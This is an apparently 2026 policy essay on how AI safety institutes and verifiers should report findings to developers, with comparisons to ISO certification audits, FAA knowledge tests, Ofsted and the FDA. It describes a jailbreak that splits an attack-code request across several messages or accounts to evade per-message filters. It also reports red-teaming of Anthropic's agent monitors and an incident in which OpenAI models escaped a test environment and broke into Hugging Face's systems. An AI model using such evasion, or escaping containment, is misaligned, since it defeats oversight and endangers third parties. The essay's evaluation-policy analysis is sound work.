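Under the standard, an auditor who finds that a company doesn't meet a requirement records a "nonconformity". The auditor must name the requirement, state clearly what is wrong and identify the evidence in detail. The auditor and the company then discuss it to make sure the evidence is accurate and the company understands the problem. If they still disagree, the auditor records the disagreement. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and several minor ones about the same requirement can together count as a major one.

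The auditor must "refrain from suggesting the cause of nonconformities or their solution". The company has to analyse the cause and propose a correction by a deadline, and the certification body then reviews the proposal.

Suppose a company requires managers to remove a departing employee's computer access within a day. An auditor checks 20 people who left and finds that three still had access a month later. The auditor can report all of this but can't tell the company to connect its staff database to its login system.

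The main reason for the rule is what the standard calls a self-review threat. If the company followed that advice from its auditor, former employees might still have access the next year because the personnel department updates the database late. To report the problem, the auditor would have to admit that the advice had failed. Even an honest auditor might miss the problem, having assumed from the start that the database was up to date. The company could also object that it had only done what the auditor advised.

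The ban on consultancy covers the whole certification body, even if it is part of a government. If a related organisation has advised the client, the certification body can reduce the threat to impartiality by waiting at least two years before certifying the client's system. The same wait applies to auditors who have worked as the client's consultants. The rules for information security are stricter. European Accreditation explained in March 2025 that a certification body can't use an auditor who also carries out the client's internal security audits, and that this ban has no two-year limit.

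Auditors may still explain what a requirement means, point out opportunities for improvement and share good practice that isn't confidential, as long as they don't offer solutions specific to the client.

A drawback of the rule is that an auditor who has visited 50 similar companies may know a good repair but not be allowed to suggest it. *Certification bodies’ interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, a study of South Africa, describes companies that changed certification bodies in search of reliability and value. It also cites calls for audits to do more than check compliance. However, most of the complaints it lists are about incompetent or commercialised auditors, and more advice from an incompetent auditor is unlikely to help.

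### Whether the rule suits AI institutes

In 2025 the British and American institutes worked much more closely with OpenAI and Anthropic than a certification auditor could have. It is unclear from the companies' accounts how much the testers helped design the fixes, but the self-review argument would apply to any fixes they did help design.

The argument is weaker for jailbreaks than for audits, because testers have less room to be lenient. If the chatbot still writes working attack code, a tester can't easily report that it doesn't. The institutes also don't certify models, so less depends on a retest. And the British testers jailbroke GPT-5.6 repeatedly, which suggests that the collaboration hadn't made them lenient.

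Testers have to decide which attacks to try and when to stop. Suppose a tester advises a developer to make its filter read whole conversations. At the retest, the same tester may spend hours splitting a request across messages and never think of dividing the task between two accounts, which the new filter can't detect. The report would then be too favourable, even though nobody acted in bad faith. The risk is greater in behaviour tests, where an evaluator often has to judge whether a piece of reasoning is deceptive.

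AI institutes shouldn't copy the ban on suggesting causes. "The safeguards check each message separately" is a cause, and among the most useful things a tester can tell a developer. The institute could report any cause it can demonstrate.

For remedies, the standard's distinction between general information and specific solutions is more useful. An institute could explain that splitting a task across messages defeats filters that check one message at a time, and point to published defences, without designing the new filter. I would make an exception for emergencies, where a tester who knows which setting would fix a vulnerability in a product that is already public should tell the company.

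In either case, someone who gave no advice should lead the retest. A two-year wait would be impractical, but an institute can usually find a colleague who wasn't involved.

Some people who want strict independence still accept that evaluators can give advice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors of AI companies disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. But they also expect audit reports to include recommendations.

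### Pilots learn the subject they missed, but not the question

Before their flying exam, most American pilots take a multiple-choice knowledge test set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Afterwards they get a one-page report. The sample in the FAA's *Airman Knowledge Test Report* (2025) shows the score, the word "pass" or "fail", and codes for the subjects of the questions the candidate got wrong. In the code PA.IX.A.K3, for example, PA stands for the private pilot standards for aeroplanes, IX for emergency operations, A for emergency descents and K3 for the third knowledge item on that topic. The candidate can look up the code in a public document, but the report doesn't include the question itself.

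The codes affect both retests and the later flying exam. Under FAA rules (2025), a pilot who fails the test can retake it only after an instructor has given extra training and confirmed that the pilot is ready. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also requires an instructor to certify before the flying exam that the pilot now knows the deficient subjects. The examiner may then ask about those subjects in the oral part of the exam, according to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

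The FAA used to reveal far more. From the mid-1980s, it published its whole question bank. The bank for private pilots eventually held 915 questions, and each test used 60 of them. FAA records from 2002 show that the test took 73 minutes on average, but at least one candidate finished in two minutes.

In *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests*, Casner, Jones and colleagues (2004) investigated whether candidates were learning the subject or only the questions. Forty-eight student pilots who had just taken the real test each took one of two extra tests that mixed published questions with altered or new ones.

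| Type of question | Average score on published questions | Average score on changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and chart reading, with different data | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| Knowledge, with a new question about the same concept | 87.5% | 64.6% |

The pass mark is 70%, so the average student would have passed on the published knowledge questions and failed on the new ones. The new questions may have been harder, although three flight instructors had tried to make sure they weren't. Rewording the published knowledge questions or shuffling their answers did not change the scores. An AI institute that only rewords its questions when it retests a model could miss the same problem.

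In July 2003 the FAA began to restrict what it released, and it now keeps live questions secret. It still tells people which topics it has added or dropped, according to FAA's *Airman Testing Community Advisory* (2025). Such notice matters to candidates. In 2011 new questions appeared without warning, and more than half of those who then took one instructor test failed, according to AOPA's *Knowledge-test revisions surprise, scores suffer*. AOPA, a pilots' association, accepted that the FAA could change its questions but wanted it to consult instructors first. Banks made a similar complaint about the Federal Reserve's hidden models.

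A report made up of codes is useful only if the codes are accurate. Flying's *Implementing The ACS* describes private pilot reports that linked missed questions to codes for flying skills and risk management, although a written exam should test only knowledge. The FAA didn't know about the mismatch until the writer pointed it out. Candidates who can't see the questions afterward have little chance of noticing such errors. They can comment on a question during the test, but the FAA stopped reviewing individual results at the end of 2021.

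### A pilot-style report for a model

An AI institute could use the same method for a fixed question bank. It would first publish a list of, say, 20 subject areas with a code for each. The invented chatbot's report might then read:

| Part of the report | What the developer reads |
|---|---|
| Result | Pass (failure limit 5%) |
| HK.2.S | Attack code, with the task split across messages |
| HK.3.A | Phishing emails, requested in a single message |

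The developer could write its own split tasks, find the weakness in its filter and repair it without seeing any of the institute's requests.

The list of areas still reveals up to 20 bits about the hidden items, because each of the 20 areas either appears or doesn't. By the earlier formula, the failure rate measured on 1,000 hidden items could then differ from the true rate by up to about 9 points, compared with about 5 for a verdict alone. Five such reports would raise that limit to 19 points. The institute could therefore list the areas after the first test of each model and give only verdicts after retests.

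The FAA also publishes the codes that candidates miss most often. FAA's *Frequently Missed Knowledge Test Airman Certification Standard (ACS) Codes* (2025) shows that about 73% of answers on PA.IX.A.K3 were wrong in the year to June 2025. An AI institute could likewise publish weaknesses that several developers share, without naming the developers. The FAA mixes unscored questions into its tests to find out how well those questions work. An institute could do the same with new items to learn how hard they are before relying on them.

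The method suits capability tests better than jailbreaks. A student pilot can use the code to find the topic in a textbook, but an engineer fixing a serious jailbreak also needs the attack itself.

### England's school report cards

Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, used to give each state school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Its reports also contained separate grades and several pages of text, but the overall grade got most of the attention.

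In January 2023 Ruth Perry, the head of a primary school in Reading, killed herself after inspectors judged her school inadequate. They had rated the teaching and the pupils' behaviour good but found serious failings in leadership, including the school's arrangements for keeping children safe. A coroner later ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. The government ended overall grades for state schools in September 2024, arguing that they gave parents too little information and put too much pressure on schools.

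Since November 2025 inspectors have issued report cards instead. They grade areas such as achievement, inclusion, and attendance and behaviour on a five-point scale, briefly explain each grade, and report separately whether the school meets the standards for keeping children safe. A report on an AI model could use the same layout to keep a good average from hiding a critical failure, or one failure from hiding everything else. Teaching unions objected that a set of grades could put as much pressure on schools as a single grade.

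There is little evidence on whether more detailed reports improve schools. The economists Rebecca Allen and Simon Burgess compared English secondary schools that had only just failed an inspection with schools that had only just passed. Over the next few years, exam results at the schools that failed improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation more. But both groups had received written reports, so the difference probably came from the verdict and the pressure that followed it. The report cards are too new for a similar study.

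### The four systems side by side

| | Medicines | Certification | Pilot tests | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | None on Form 483, refusal in the letter | Certificate or no certificate | Score, with pass or fail | One grade per area |
| Deficiency | Linked to a law or regulation | Linked to a requirement, major or minor | Subject code | Described by area |
| Evidence | Specific conditions or study results | In detail | Withheld | Summarised |
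| Test items | No secret questions | Audit plan shared in advance | Secret | Public criteria |
| Remedy | Left to the company on Form 483, sometimes recommended in the letter | Auditor may not propose one | Left to the instructor | Broad priorities |

Only the pilot examiners have a question bank to protect, and only they withhold the evidence. A factory inspector who describes a dirty machine reveals almost nothing about the next inspection. AI institutes have both kinds of evidence. Describing a jailbreak, like describing the dirty machine, reveals little about future tests, but disclosing questions from a bank could reveal what is on them.

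The FDA's refusal letters recommend steps to the company, and the agency then judges the new application. A request for another clinical trial still fits the rule against proposing remedies, because it specifies what evidence the FDA needs, not how to make the drug work. An AI institute could likewise specify the evidence it needs after a failed safeguard test. It might write, "Show that failures stay below 5% when users split a task across up to ten messages," and let the developer decide how to achieve this.

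### What a model is deficient against

Inspectors and certifiers in all four systems compare what they see with an agreed standard, such as a regulation or a published list of what a pilot must know. AI institutes mostly don't have one. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are "nascent". If a chatbot writes attack code in 3% of attempts, no general rule establishes whether that is a deficiency. The problem is worse for capability tests, since being good at chemistry isn't a fault in itself.

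An institute could hold each developer to its own published policies, much as certification auditors check a company against its own documented procedures as well as the standard. But if one company promises that its chatbot will never write attack code and another promises only to reduce misuse, the same jailbreak clearly breaches the first promise and may not breach the second. Companies would then have a reason to keep their promises vague.

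The institute could instead publish its own criteria before testing, such as the 5% limit. That would treat every company alike, although a company could fairly ask why the limit isn't 2% or 10%.

Until there are agreed standards, Form 483 is probably the best format to follow, because it lets an investigator record a problem without ruling on it. An institute's entry could give the relevant promise or criterion, if there is one, followed by what the testers saw and how often. If nothing applies, the institute could write, "No published criterion covers this." After a few dozen tests, governments would see from those entries which standards they most need to write.

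## What governments and developers owe each other after a test

Even a clearly written finding improves safety only if the developer acts on it. The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looked for public evidence of how often developers act on findings.

### How often companies document a response

The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. They counted 1,120 distinct findings and then narrowed them down.

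| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, which may be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, documented company response | 154 (86%) |

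To count as a response, a mitigation had to be specific (such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access) and proportionate to the risk. The company also had to describe it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response.

There is little record of policymakers acting either. The researchers found some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

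The 86% would include any faults that companies repaired quietly, or addressed with a new safeguard they announced without crediting the people who found the weakness, so the share that companies ignored may be smaller. If companies quietly repaired half of the 154 faults, the true share of repaired faults would be 57%. If they quietly repaired a tenth of them, it would be 22%. The study can't distinguish between these cases.

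The sample also leaves out much of the work that government institutes do. In 2025 the British institute privately sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. A study of published reports will miss any fault that the two sides found and repaired privately, and those may be the faults that companies repair most reliably.

Companies like to announce their repairs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2025, so a company's silence is at least weak evidence that it made none. But an announced repair doesn't necessarily work. OpenAI publicly described its updates after the British institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, although the institute couldn't check whether the final version worked.

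The researchers found "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify. They recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. An institute could make the next study much more informative by publishing the status of each finding, such as "repaired and retested", "repaired, not retested" or "no reply".

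### Reasons for a verdict that can stop a release

Governments also have obligations to developers, particularly when a bad result can delay a launch. In China, for example, a company can get a verdict without a clear explanation.

Chinese officials must test and approve a chatbot before a company can offer it to the public. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, a Financial Times article from July 2024, describes a company in Hangzhou that failed its first test. An employee told the newspaper that the reason wasn't very clear, so the company asked its peers what they had done, then guessed and adjusted. It passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. This is one anonymous account, so it may not be typical.

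The company did have some published criteria. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a document on testing these services, which became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. A company that knows both limits may still not know which of the officials' questions its chatbot got wrong, or whether it missed either limit by one question or by a hundred.

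Much of the Chinese test concerns political censorship, which the British and American institutes don't test for. But a company that has to guess why it failed a hacking test will also probably block too much, and it may still miss the real fault.

The European Union gives developers more protection. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies, if the developer's documents aren't enough to show this, or to investigate a "systemic" risk, roughly one that could do serious harm across the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever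 is higher.

Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. An authority that takes action against a product must state the exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal and by when. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to present its case. In an emergency, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

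These rights apply to measures taken against a developer, but it's less clear that they apply to the test itself. If the AI Office finds a moderately worrying weakness and the Commission takes no action, Article 94 doesn't entitle the developer to learn about it. The article also doesn't mention transcripts or reproduction steps, so "exact grounds" might include much less than engineers need to fix the weakness.

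An institute can give reasons without revealing its test. A letter about the invented chatbot could read, "Version 3.2 failed because it gave usable help in 18 of 200 attempts (9%), and our limit is 5%. Most failures involved attack code, with the task split across several messages. We will withdraw our objection if you show that the failure rate for split tasks is below 5%." The developer learns what went wrong, how badly, and what would change the result, without seeing any of the institute's requests.

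When the grounds for a verdict are classified, the government can give the company an unclassified summary and let a cleared employee of the company check it against the full report. Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified American hacking tests, requires neither. An unexplained secret verdict may be tolerable while it has no consequences, but American companies have reason to think their launches depend on these verdicts.

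### What the FRONTIER Act would require

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who tests the models and in how much the government must approve.

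The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set detailed deadlines for what happens after an assessment. The largest developers (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years) would have to hire a private, government-licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations adequately control catastrophic risks. The table applies the deadlines to a report that arrives on 1 March 2027.

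| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer simultaneously | At least every six months | 1 March |
| The developer describes, in writing, the repairs it has made or intends to make | 14 days after the report | 15 March |
| The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those repairs are adequate | 7 days after the developer's reply | 22 March |
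| The developer sends the government a summary of the main findings, with the verifier's opinion | 30 days after the report | 31 March |
| The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report | 30 days after the report | 31 March |

This is much faster than the European bank tests, in which a repair plan can arrive months after the attack. The government also sees the verifier's report when the company does, so the company can't soften it first.

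If the verifier later learns that a repair won't be adequate, or that the developer's account of it was misleading, the verifier has seven days to send both sides a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to reply. A developer that breaks the verification rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version.

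The timetable doesn't require a retest, but it should after a serious jailbreak. The verifier judges the steps the developer has taken "or intends to take" to fix the problem, so it could approve a convincing plan before anyone has changed the model. The government can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding or check a repair, but it doesn't have to.

The report also isn't required to include everything engineers need. The verifier must describe its methods and list any deficiencies and recommended corrective actions. It doesn't have to provide reproduction steps, transcripts or how often an attack worked, though the government could add such requirements by regulation. The current requirements are designed more for a review of the company's risk management than for a red team's findings.

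Certification auditors would also object to the bill having the verifier recommend repairs and then judge whether the developer's response is adequate. Auditors avoid proposing solutions so that they don't end up reviewing their own advice. The bill's licensing rules partly make up for this. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report faults in writing, but also a reason to pad its reports with minor ones, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

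These duties apply to private verifiers. If CAISI tested the same model under a voluntary agreement, the timetable would not require it to tell the developer anything.

### How the bills treat orders to stop a release

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers emergency orders more thoroughly. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could be based on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding.

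Every order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, so a company in the position of the Hangzhou chatbot maker would at least know what it had to fix. Once the company met those conditions, the secretary would have to lift the order. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the risk was too imminent. After the order was issued, the company could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could go to court in Washington.

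This procedure would be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might therefore have prevented the government from using export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, though the government could perhaps still have used them by giving a different reason.

Some of this may already be out of date. Targeted News Service reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules in several areas, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, is not a formal sponsor of the new one.

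Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and it relies on private verifiers. The government's reasons matter more in a licensing system than in an emergency one, because the company can't launch without approval. A delay can then do as much damage as a refusal, so a licensing law needs a deadline for the decision as well as a right to an explanation.

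The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "strong government oversight and due process" but doesn't explain what due process would include.

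The secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the right to reasons and a hearing came with those later measures, companies could face emergency orders for a year and a half without it. Congress could avoid this by having the right and the power take effect on the same day.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government acts first and the company challenges the order afterwards. Anthropic's approach would protect a developer from a mistaken verdict, but a dangerous model might stay in use during the court case. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*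 (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is today. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft that would have overridden some state laws.

### What a developer should promise in return

Detailed findings create a lot of work for an evaluator, because it must replace any hidden test questions it reveals. Suppose an institute reveals 20 hidden questions in a report on ten faults, and its experts need 60 hours to write replacements. That is six hours of work per repair if the developer fixes all ten faults, but 60 if it fixes only one. An evaluator can reasonably ask the developer for some commitments before revealing its questions.

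The most basic commitment is a written reply. It needn't be long, and the developer's engineers will have worked out most of its contents anyway. A reply about the split-task jailbreak might look like this:

| Part of the reply | What the institute reads |
|---|---|
| Does the company accept the finding? | Yes. Our engineers reproduced it in 6 of 10 tries. |
| Cause | Our filter reads one message at a time. Our own tests used only single messages, so we missed this. |
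| Repair | By 2 April the filter will read whole conversations. |
| Protection until then | Only approved customers can ask for help with attack code. |
| Side effects | The new filter may block some ordinary programming questions. |
| Retest | Version 3.3 will be ready on 3 April. We will keep version 3.2 running for comparison. |

The developer should also be free to disagree. It might reply that the "attack code" was a harmless classroom exercise, or that the fix would block too many legitimate users for a small gain in safety. The institute could then record the disagreement, as a certification auditor does. Requiring developers to accept every recommendation would be dangerous, because evaluators make mistakes and usually know less about the product than the developers do.

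The company's deadline to respond should depend on how dangerous the fault is and whether the model is already public. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so a day or two is realistic for replying to an urgent report, though often not for finishing a repair. Two weeks, as in the FRONTIER Act, seems fine for a weakness that needs a new design. That is too long if the model launches next week, so the agreement should also state which findings the company must answer before release.

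After a serious finding, the developer should let the institute retest the version that customers will get. The institute has to book staff for the retest in advance, because it isn't fair to ask a developer to wait for a retest that nobody has time to run.

When the findings concern a model's behaviour, the company should also promise not to train on the transcripts. The institute usually can't check this, so the company could log who opens the transcripts and let an outside auditor inspect the log.

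If a developer breaks its promises, an institute could reasonably give it less detail about questions from a hidden bank next time. The institute should still report serious working jailbreaks in full, because otherwise the people whom attackers might harm would suffer for the company's poor record. It should put pressure on the company by other means, such as publishing that it didn't reply.

### Cost, delay and lost access

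Replying to reports seems to take a modest amount of work. If a developer receives 15 reports in a summer and spends two working days on each reply, that is 30 days of one engineer's time. The repairs take far more work, but a company that takes safety seriously has to make them anyway. Smaller developers would find replying harder, and the FRONTIER Act's duties to reply to a verifier apply only to very large developers.

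A more serious objection is that retesting delays the launch. Suppose a retest takes two days and a stubborn jailbreak needs three rounds of repair. The retests alone take six days, and a competitor may launch in that time. An institute can limit the harm by holding up a launch only for the worst findings, and by letting the company start with a small group of trusted users. But testing before release has to be able to delay a launch, because otherwise the results are mostly useful for the next model.

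Written findings also create legal risk. If a chatbot later helps someone attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers will want the report that warned the company about this weakness. The SAFE AI Act would increase the risk, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A company with records of a fix and a retest is in a much better position than one that never replied, so liability should encourage companies to reply. But it may also lead some companies to avoid receiving detailed findings, which is a problem for any voluntary system.

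The objection that worries the institutes most is that they could lose companies' cooperation. Britain's institute relies on voluntary access, and if it demands written replies within two days and publishes a list of companies that missed the deadline, those companies may stop cooperating. Anthropic has already released one model without British testing beforehand.

Still, developers' threat to leave a voluntary agreement is weaker than it was. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which is far more intrusive than answering a letter. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An Illinois law requires an independent audit every year. A company that refuses reasonable duties under a voluntary agreement may soon face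 stricter ones by law, perhaps from officials who understand its products less well.

An institute could begin with duties that take the company little effort, such as naming a contact and replying to every high-severity finding. In the first year it could publish only totals, for example "developers answered 31 of 40 serious findings and we confirmed 22 repairs", and name companies later. This would still improve on what the public is told now, though the public deserves more.

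### Evaluators who work inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a closer arrangement, in which independent evaluators would have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually in the company's offices. They would focus on how the company uses AI internally, including whether its monitoring catches misbehaving agents. Stephen Casper worked on both this proposal and the Belfer study, so the two aren't fully independent arguments for stronger follow-up.

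There have been two trials. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days on site. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

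Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, so that evaluators can check whether a repair still works after the company changes its systems. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government.

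Embedding evaluators with the developer would remove much of the difficulty of writing findings down. An evaluator who sits near the engineers can show them a failure and find out the same day whether they understood it. But evaluators on site will see commercial secrets, some by accident, and the proposal includes supervision, vetting and cooling-off periods to reduce that risk. Familiarity with the engineers may also make evaluators more lenient. Running hidden questions on the company's own computers probably reveals them to the company, so embedded teams should not bring the question bank on site.

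### What the public should learn

Under the proposal, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, covering their evidence, its limitations and any recommendations the developer hasn't addressed. The developer would see a draft and could remove sensitive information under narrow rules, but it couldn't remove a finding for being embarrassing. The evaluator would have the final say on the rest and would tell readers if a deletion mattered to the conclusions.

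In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that its other reports hadn't needed a company's approval. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything important, though METR deserves credit for at least warning them. Before the test, an evaluator should get a written agreement that it can publish its findings, because it will have little bargaining power once it has found something bad.

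Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes the report and makes the redactions. Federal or participating state officials can challenge a redaction that seems too broad, and the regulator can read the full report to settle the dispute within 30 days. This check is useful, but it works only if an official notices the problem. When drug companies summarised the FDA's refusal letters, they left out most of what the FDA had told them, which is a good argument for having the evaluator publish and redact the report instead.

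Findings about a company's procedures are better suited to detailed publication than jailbreaks are. For example, the public would learn a lot from a finding that nobody reviewed 40% of the alerts, and publishing it would help an attacker only a little. A one-line public entry is enough for a jailbreak.

The American government, by contrast, is sharing less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the centre formerly called CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. It did release its draft guide on uplift that month, but the guide covers methods rather than how particular models performed.

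### Other developers and other governments

A weakness in one company's safeguards is often present in another's. If the institute finds that splitting a task across messages defeats one chatbot, it should try the same method on the others it can access. Each company whose chatbot fails should get a report about its own model. This takes longer than sending everyone the original report, but it avoids revealing how the first company built its filter and shows each affected company that its own model has the problem.

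The institute shouldn't wait for the first company's repair before it does this, because attackers who discover the trick will try it on other companies' models too. It should delay only if the attack depends on confidential information from the first company, and then it could ask that company for permission to share a general description.

Sharing results with other governments is harder, because the developer usually gave its model to one government for a particular purpose. The British and American institutes have tested models together and shared results, with the companies' cooperation. A country with no institute may have hospitals that a jailbreak found elsewhere could endanger. The government that ran the test could tell that country how severe the jailbreak is, which version of the model it affects and what the retest showed, and the country could ask for more if it needs to act.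 European bank regulators can rely on another country's attestation in much the same way.

A developer is entitled to know in advance who will read the findings. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. A company willing to show its weaknesses to technical staff may be less willing to show them to political staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, only officials with a specific need could see developers' confidential reports on incidents and catastrophic risks. The institutes could put the same limit in their voluntary agreements now, list the offices that may receive results, and promise to tell the company before adding another.
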